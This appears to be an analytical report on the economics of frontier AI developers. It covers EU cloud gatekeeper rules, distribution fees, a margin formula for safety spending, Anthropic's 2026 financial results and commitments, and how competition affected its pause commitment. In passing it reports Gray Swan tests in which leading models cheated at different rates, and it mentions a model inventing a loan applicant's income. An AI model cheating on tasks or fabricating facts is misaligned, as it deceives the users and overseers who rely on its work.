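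The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026) makes the more basic objection that companies do not rely on cloud services to reach European consumers, so clouds are not gateways at all. The Chamber, a business lobby, would prefer the EU to use ordinary competition law, which requires evidence against a particular practice. The Commission responds that businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail run their consumer services on these clouds. Each side is right about part of the market, since a bank can use the cloud to run both a mobile app for its customers and an internal system that reads loan files.

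The DMA will require Amazon and Microsoft to let customers switch between software services on their clouds and move their data continuously. Kirkwood adds that few of the law's other duties suit cloud services well, because its drafters had other kinds of platform in mind. A third Commission inquiry is still examining whether the duties need to change. Two existing duties could matter to model developers. Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, cites a Commission official as saying that a gatekeeper cannot use information from services hosted on its cloud to compete with them, or impose disproportionate penalties on customers who end their contracts.

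Amazon argues that the designation could discourage investment in data centres and raise costs for European organisations. *Cloud Hidden, Rationale Unknown* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, had already criticised the preliminary decision in July. The cost is hard to predict until the companies decide how to comply. Less investment would hurt developers such as Anthropic, which need more computing power than they can easily get, so they could end up worse off even if the rule improved their terms.

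### What a developer would gain

Lower egress fees alone would barely help a model developer, because sending the bank's loan files costs only 45 cents a month and the main expense of moving is rebuilding the bank's systems.

If authorities also make those systems easier to move, the gain will depend on which clouds a developer already sells through. Suppose businesses would spend $100 million a year on a model if their own cloud offered it. Of this, $40 million would come from Amazon's customers, $35 million from Microsoft's and $25 million from Google's.

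| Developer sells through | Sales now | Sales if a fifth of the demand on other clouds can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft only | $35 million | $48 million |
| All three clouds | $100 million | $100 million |

The developer on one cloud gains 37%, while the developer on all three gains no sales because every customer can already buy its model. Gemini is now the only leading closed model that businesses can get from just one large cloud. Easier switching could therefore bring the most new customers to Google, whose cloud the Commission has not designated. A start-up with a single distribution contract could benefit similarly.

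Anthropic would still gain some bargaining power, because more of its customers could follow Claude to Microsoft or Google if its deal with Amazon failed. The benefit would be limited to Europe unless Amazon offered the same terms elsewhere.

The DMA's rule on information could help a developer that sells through every major cloud more than easier switching would. If Amazon could not use what it learns from hosting Claude to sell its own Nova models, it would have more trouble identifying Claude's best customers and undercutting the price they pay. But Amazon also learns about Anthropic as an investor and through contract negotiations, and the rule may not cover that knowledge. An outsider would struggle to prove that a well-timed discount was based on confidential data.

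None of these measures directly forbids a cloud platform from demanding exclusive rights to a developer's models. OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated an end to their exclusive arrangement, and a smaller developer could still sign a similar one.

Committed-spend agreements also remain largely unaffected. The DMA's limit on termination penalties may help a customer that wants to leave AWS, but not one like the firm with the $10 million commitment, which wants to stay there and buy only its model elsewhere.

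## What margin is left for a safety-oriented developer

After a platform takes its fee, the developer has to pay for the computers that run the model and for any safety measures that come with each sale. The remainder is the developer's contribution margin, which has to cover research, staff and profit.

### The margin on $100 of model use

For each unit sold:

margin = p(1 − σφ) − c − s

p is the price, σ the share of sales made through clouds, φ the distribution fee and c the cost of serving the model. s is the cost of safety measures that grow with sales, such as automated monitors and the staff who review flagged requests. It excludes long-term safety research, which the developer pays for out of the margin.

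Suppose one unit of model use sells for $100. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through clouds, and the cloud fee in 2025 was about 16%, so fees average $7.68 per unit across all sales. If serving a unit costs $35 and the developer spends nothing on safety, its margin is $57.32. Safety measures costing $5 per unit reduce the margin to $52.32.

To recover that $5, the developer has to raise its price by more than $5, because the platforms take their share of the increase too:

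price rise = s ÷ (1 − σφ) = $5 ÷ 0.9232 = $5.42

At the 35% fee estimated for the first half of 2026, the rise would be $6.01.

A developer that enforces its rules may also sell less. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue, so suppose strict enforcement costs a developer 6% of its sales. A premium covers both the safety measures and the lost sales when:

(1 − L) × (p₂(1 − σφ) − c − s) ≥ p₁(1 − σφ) − c

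L is the share of sales lost, p₁ the old price and p₂ the price with the premium.

| What the premium has to cover | Premium needed at a 16% fee | Premium needed at a 35% fee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures costing $5 | $5.42 | $6.01 |
| The same, plus 6% of sales lost | $9.38 | $9.71 |
| The same, if the developer cannot reduce its computing bill | $11.80 | $12.39 |

Without any premium, the developer in the second row would earn 14% less at the 16% fee.

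A 9.4% premium would add 10 cents to the bank's $1.08 loan memo. In the earlier example, the safer model saved the bank about $2 a file even with loan officers checking the work, so the bank should be happy to pay the premium if it can tell which model is safer. Current prices show little sign that buyers pay such a premium.

### Which term matters most

The next table starts from the $52.32 margin, with a 16% fee and $5 of safety costs, and changes one term at a time.

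| Change | New margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay a 10% safety premium | $61.55 | +$9.23 |
| The fee rises from 16% to 35% | $43.20 | −$9.12 |
| Safety costs double to $10 | $47.32 | −$5.00 |
| Serving costs rise from $35 to $62, their estimated 2025 level | $25.32 | −$27.00 |
| The price falls by 20%, as it did from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | $33.86 | −$18.46 |

A 10% price increase adds $9.23 to the margin, more than a 10% cut in either serving costs or the fee. The cut in serving costs adds $3.50, and the cut in the fee, from 16% to 14.4%, adds 77 cents.

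Serving costs have fallen by much more than any plausible safety premium would add to prices. If Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are right about how quickly costs fell, Anthropic gained about three times as much per unit from cheaper serving as it would from a 10% premium. But rivals' costs fall too, so competition can force prices down. One price cut like Fable's would cost a developer twice what that premium brings in.

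### Anthropic's third quarter

On November 2, Anthropic amended its prospectus to add unaudited results for July to September 2026, and Rijo quotes these figures from the filing. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives the costs for 2025.

| | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
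| Other operating costs | $5.32 billion | about $5.0 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$8.06 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | unknown | 19% | 15% |

The operating result is revenue minus all the costs of running the company, including research. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. If the short-term computing cost 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, three times its operating loss.

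The adjusted margin excludes donation matching and the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay. On that basis, Anthropic earned $2.46 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Neither item used cash in the quarter, but stock pay is still a cost to shareholders because each new share dilutes their stake, and without it Anthropic would have to pay its engineers some other way. Excluding only the donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, which may be the fairest figure for the underlying business.

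Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Of this, $21.9 billion came mostly from notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did. Accountants record that increase as a loss, but it does not show whether Claude is profitable to sell.

### Serving customers and training new models

Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Both figures are far below the cost in early 2025, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts at $2.51. None of these figures can be used as c in the formula, because Anthropic's computing expense also covers training new models, research and its own staff's use of Claude.

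Outside estimates of the serving cost differ widely. The estimate by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues implies about 35 cents per dollar of revenue. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, which implies a cost of about 56 cents. The later filing makes that margin look too low, since all of Anthropic's computing that quarter cost only 48 cents per dollar of revenue. PitchBook's estimate could still be right if it also deducts other costs, such as platform fees.

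Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the serving cost much lower, at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or 15 cents per dollar. He puts research computing at $9.7 billion for the same period. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total for both that is smaller than Kahn's research figure alone, so we can't rely on his split.

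If serving cost 35 cents per dollar in the third quarter, and the cloud fee and share stayed at their first-half levels, $100 of Anthropic's revenue divided roughly like this:

| Use of $100 of revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Distribution fees | $17 |
| Computing to serve customers | $35 |
| Computing for research and internal use | $23 |
| Donation matching | $12 |
| Staff and everything else | $16 |
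| Operating loss | −$3 |

Anthropic would then have had a contribution margin of about $48 before safety costs, which are included in the other rows but not listed separately. Selling Claude was very profitable on these assumptions, and the company lost money because of its other spending.

### How OpenAI and Google compare

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises them.

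| 2025 | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | $20.92 billion | $1.60 |

OpenAI and Anthropic lost similar amounts relative to their size. Part of OpenAI's loss came from serving free users, who bring in no subscription revenue, and close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI also records only its share of sales on Azure, which lowers its revenue and makes its loss per dollar of revenue look bigger. No equally detailed figures are public for OpenAI's margins in 2026, when Anthropic's improved so much.

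Google owns both the model and the cloud, so when it sells Gemini on Google Cloud, any distribution fee stays inside the company. It also uses its own chips at cost. Suppose computing that rents for $35 costs the supplier $31 to provide. After computing costs and $5 of safety costs, Google would earn $64 on a $100 sale, compared with $52 for a developer in Anthropic's position. Google could cut its price to $90 and still earn slightly more than that developer.

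That advantage is smaller if chips are scarce, since Google can't rent out the chips that run Gemini. Google Cloud's reported profits also make selling AI look cheaper than it is. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that those profits exclude the cost of training Gemini, which Alphabet reports under a separate heading. That heading, which consists mainly of shared AI research, came to $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's operating result, by contrast, includes its training costs.

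### $895 billion in commitments

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, came to about $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing. About half falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045. EconoTimes reports that $213.8 billion of the total is in deals that Anthropic has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves about $682 billion in the other deals. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments whose amounts are not fixed.

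The figure had grown to about $901 billion by the November 17 version of the prospectus, according to *L'IPO d'Anthropic* (Souissi, 2026). That is roughly four times the $216 billion that Anthropic raised in 2026. Much of that money came from the company's November share offering, which sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

The payments also start soon. Anthropic owed $69.8 billion for the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Sacra estimates that sales had reached a yearly rate of $80 billion by the end of October, so Anthropic can probably pay if it keeps growing. But its customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what it owed. Kahn notes that Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who promise a minimum spend over several years,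 because they could otherwise leave quickly.

Fixed payments can turn a fall in demand into a loss. Suppose a developer has $100 million in revenue, $60 million in computing costs and $25 million in other costs. It makes a profit of $15 million, but if those costs are fixed, it loses money once revenue falls by more than 15%.

| | Before | Sales fall 20% and computing costs fall with them | Sales fall 20% and computing costs are fixed |
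|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Computing | $60 million | $48 million | $60 million |
| Other costs | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Profit or loss | $15 million | $7 million | −$5 million |

Sales would have to fall by 37.5% to wipe out the profit if computing costs are flexible, but only by 15% if they are fixed. A 20% price cut that didn't increase use would also produce the $5 million loss, even with flexible computing costs, because the developer would still have to answer every request.

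Anthropic had good reasons to accept this risk. Computing costs less under long contracts, and if demand grows faster than expected, a developer with spare capacity keeps most of the extra revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with capacity from Anthropic Direct as it becomes available, which would lower c.

### What Anthropic spends on safety

The breakdowns of Anthropic's accounts by Sacra, Nolan and EconoTimes cover computing, stock pay and charitable donations, but give no figure for safety spending. Alphabet reports shared AI research under a single heading, so its accounts would not show any safety budget at Google either. The $5 in the formula is therefore invented. If it were accurate, Anthropic would have spent about $850 million on sales-related safety in the third quarter, more than its operating loss.

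Safety spending is hard to measure partly because it is hard to define. Training that stops Claude from inventing an applicant's income makes the model both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could call nearly all of its training "safety", or almost none of it. Separate figures for monitoring customers' use, outside testing, and research with no expected effect on sales would be more informative. The last figure would best show what the company gives up for safety.

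Some of the donation matching may also support safety work, since Anthropic employees' donations have helped fund outside testers such as Transluce. But employees choose which charities the $2.0 billion goes to, so counting it as spending on Claude's safety would be a mistake.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the prospectus for including little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies should produce a second prospectus for the public. Although a prospectus is meant to inform investors, the gap matters for a company whose legal purpose includes humanity's long-term benefit, because outsiders cannot check how much the company spends on pursuing that purpose.

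### Whether commercial success pays for safety

Supporters of Anthropic's approach can argue that a successful developer has more money for safety research and better models to study. In 2025, customers did not provide that extra money. Anthropic spent $2.76 for every dollar it earned, so investors were paying for its safety work along with everything else. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, so customers could now pay for a large safety programme.

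Extra revenue can pay for more computers just as easily as for safety work, and Anthropic has already promised suppliers about $70 billion over a year. Without a figure for safety spending, nobody outside the company can tell whether that spending has grown as fast as revenue, more slowly or not at all.

Comparing developers gives the claim little support. Google has far more money than Anthropic, yet its best model cheated more often than Anthropic's best in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI lost more money than either in 2025 and later released the model that cheated least. These are only a few models, and cheating is only one kind of unsafe behaviour, but a developer's profits were a poor guide to how its models behaved.

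Anthropic hopes to raise safety standards across the industry by setting an example that rivals copy, but Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that this requires it to remain among the leaders in a technology it calls dangerous. Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their customers. On this view, the safety research that Anthropic's success funds has to be weighed against its part in speeding up the race. The objection is weaker if rivals would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, but nobody can observe whether they would have.

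### Whether competition weakens safety

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026 is the clearest evidence that competition can weaken a safety rule. The policy sets out which safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. The earlier version committed the company to pause in some circumstances if safeguards were inadequate. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the new version replaced that commitment with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

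Anthropic argues that pausing alone would give its rivals the lead, which could make the world less safe if those rivals were less careful. This argument is reasonable, but it also favours the company's revenue, so the decision not to pause doesn't show which motive mattered more. In June, Anthropic published a report that supported keeping open the option of a slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same.

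Mowshowitz finds a similar position in the prospectus. He writes that Anthropic will give outside evaluators a place inside the company but will not unilaterally slow the development of the most advanced models. He thinks Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company, and so plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. This warning does not commit Anthropic to any action, but The State of AI argues that such warnings carry more weight in a prospectus than in marketing, because a company can be liable for what it tells investors.

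Kaplan blamed competitors, not computing bills, and Anthropic appears to have signed many of its largest contracts after February. Fixed payments could still make caution more expensive from now on. Suppose Anthropic delays a model for more testing and loses 10% of one quarter's sales, or $1.7 billion based on third-quarter revenue. It would save about $0.3 billion in distribution fees. If it could also hand back the idle computers, it would save another $0.6 billion, and its profit would fall by $0.8 billion. If it had to keep paying for them, its profit would fall by $1.4 billion, more than half its adjusted profit for the quarter.

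During a delay, Anthropic could still use some of that capacity for research or for the testing itself. Fixed payments also mean that Anthropic loses more money when a safety failure drives customers away. If an incident would lose 10% of a quarter's sales, a $100 million safeguard is worth buying when it lowers the chance of the incident by 7 percentage points. With flexible computing costs, it would have to lower the chance by 12 points. The commitments therefore give Anthropic more reason to prevent failures that customers would notice and punish, but no added reason to prevent harms that fall on other people.

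Anthropic's ownership protects it from some of this pressure, because outside investors can't outvote the founders to demand faster releases. But Anthropic still has to pay Google, and it may need to raise money again from investors, who can refuse to buy new shares. PitchBook estimated in mid-2026 that Anthropic would be worth 70% to 81% less than a fair valuation if its gross margin fell below 35%. If accountants count monitoring as a cost of serving customers, spending $5 on it for every $100 of sales lowers that margin by five percentage points.

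Anthropic's record so far fits the idea that it keeps the rules that cost it least. It held to its limits on military use, but the Pentagon contract was worth under 1% of its revenue. It replaced its data-retention rule within months when large customers objected, and it dropped the pause commitment, which could have cost the most. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the new retention rule may be the better safeguard. But The State of AI reports a similar account from Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He thinks the company's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing.

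Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that threshold, which is set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, would trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz describes AI that speeds up the development of better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The extra rules would therefore apply to the work where delay would hurt Anthropic most.
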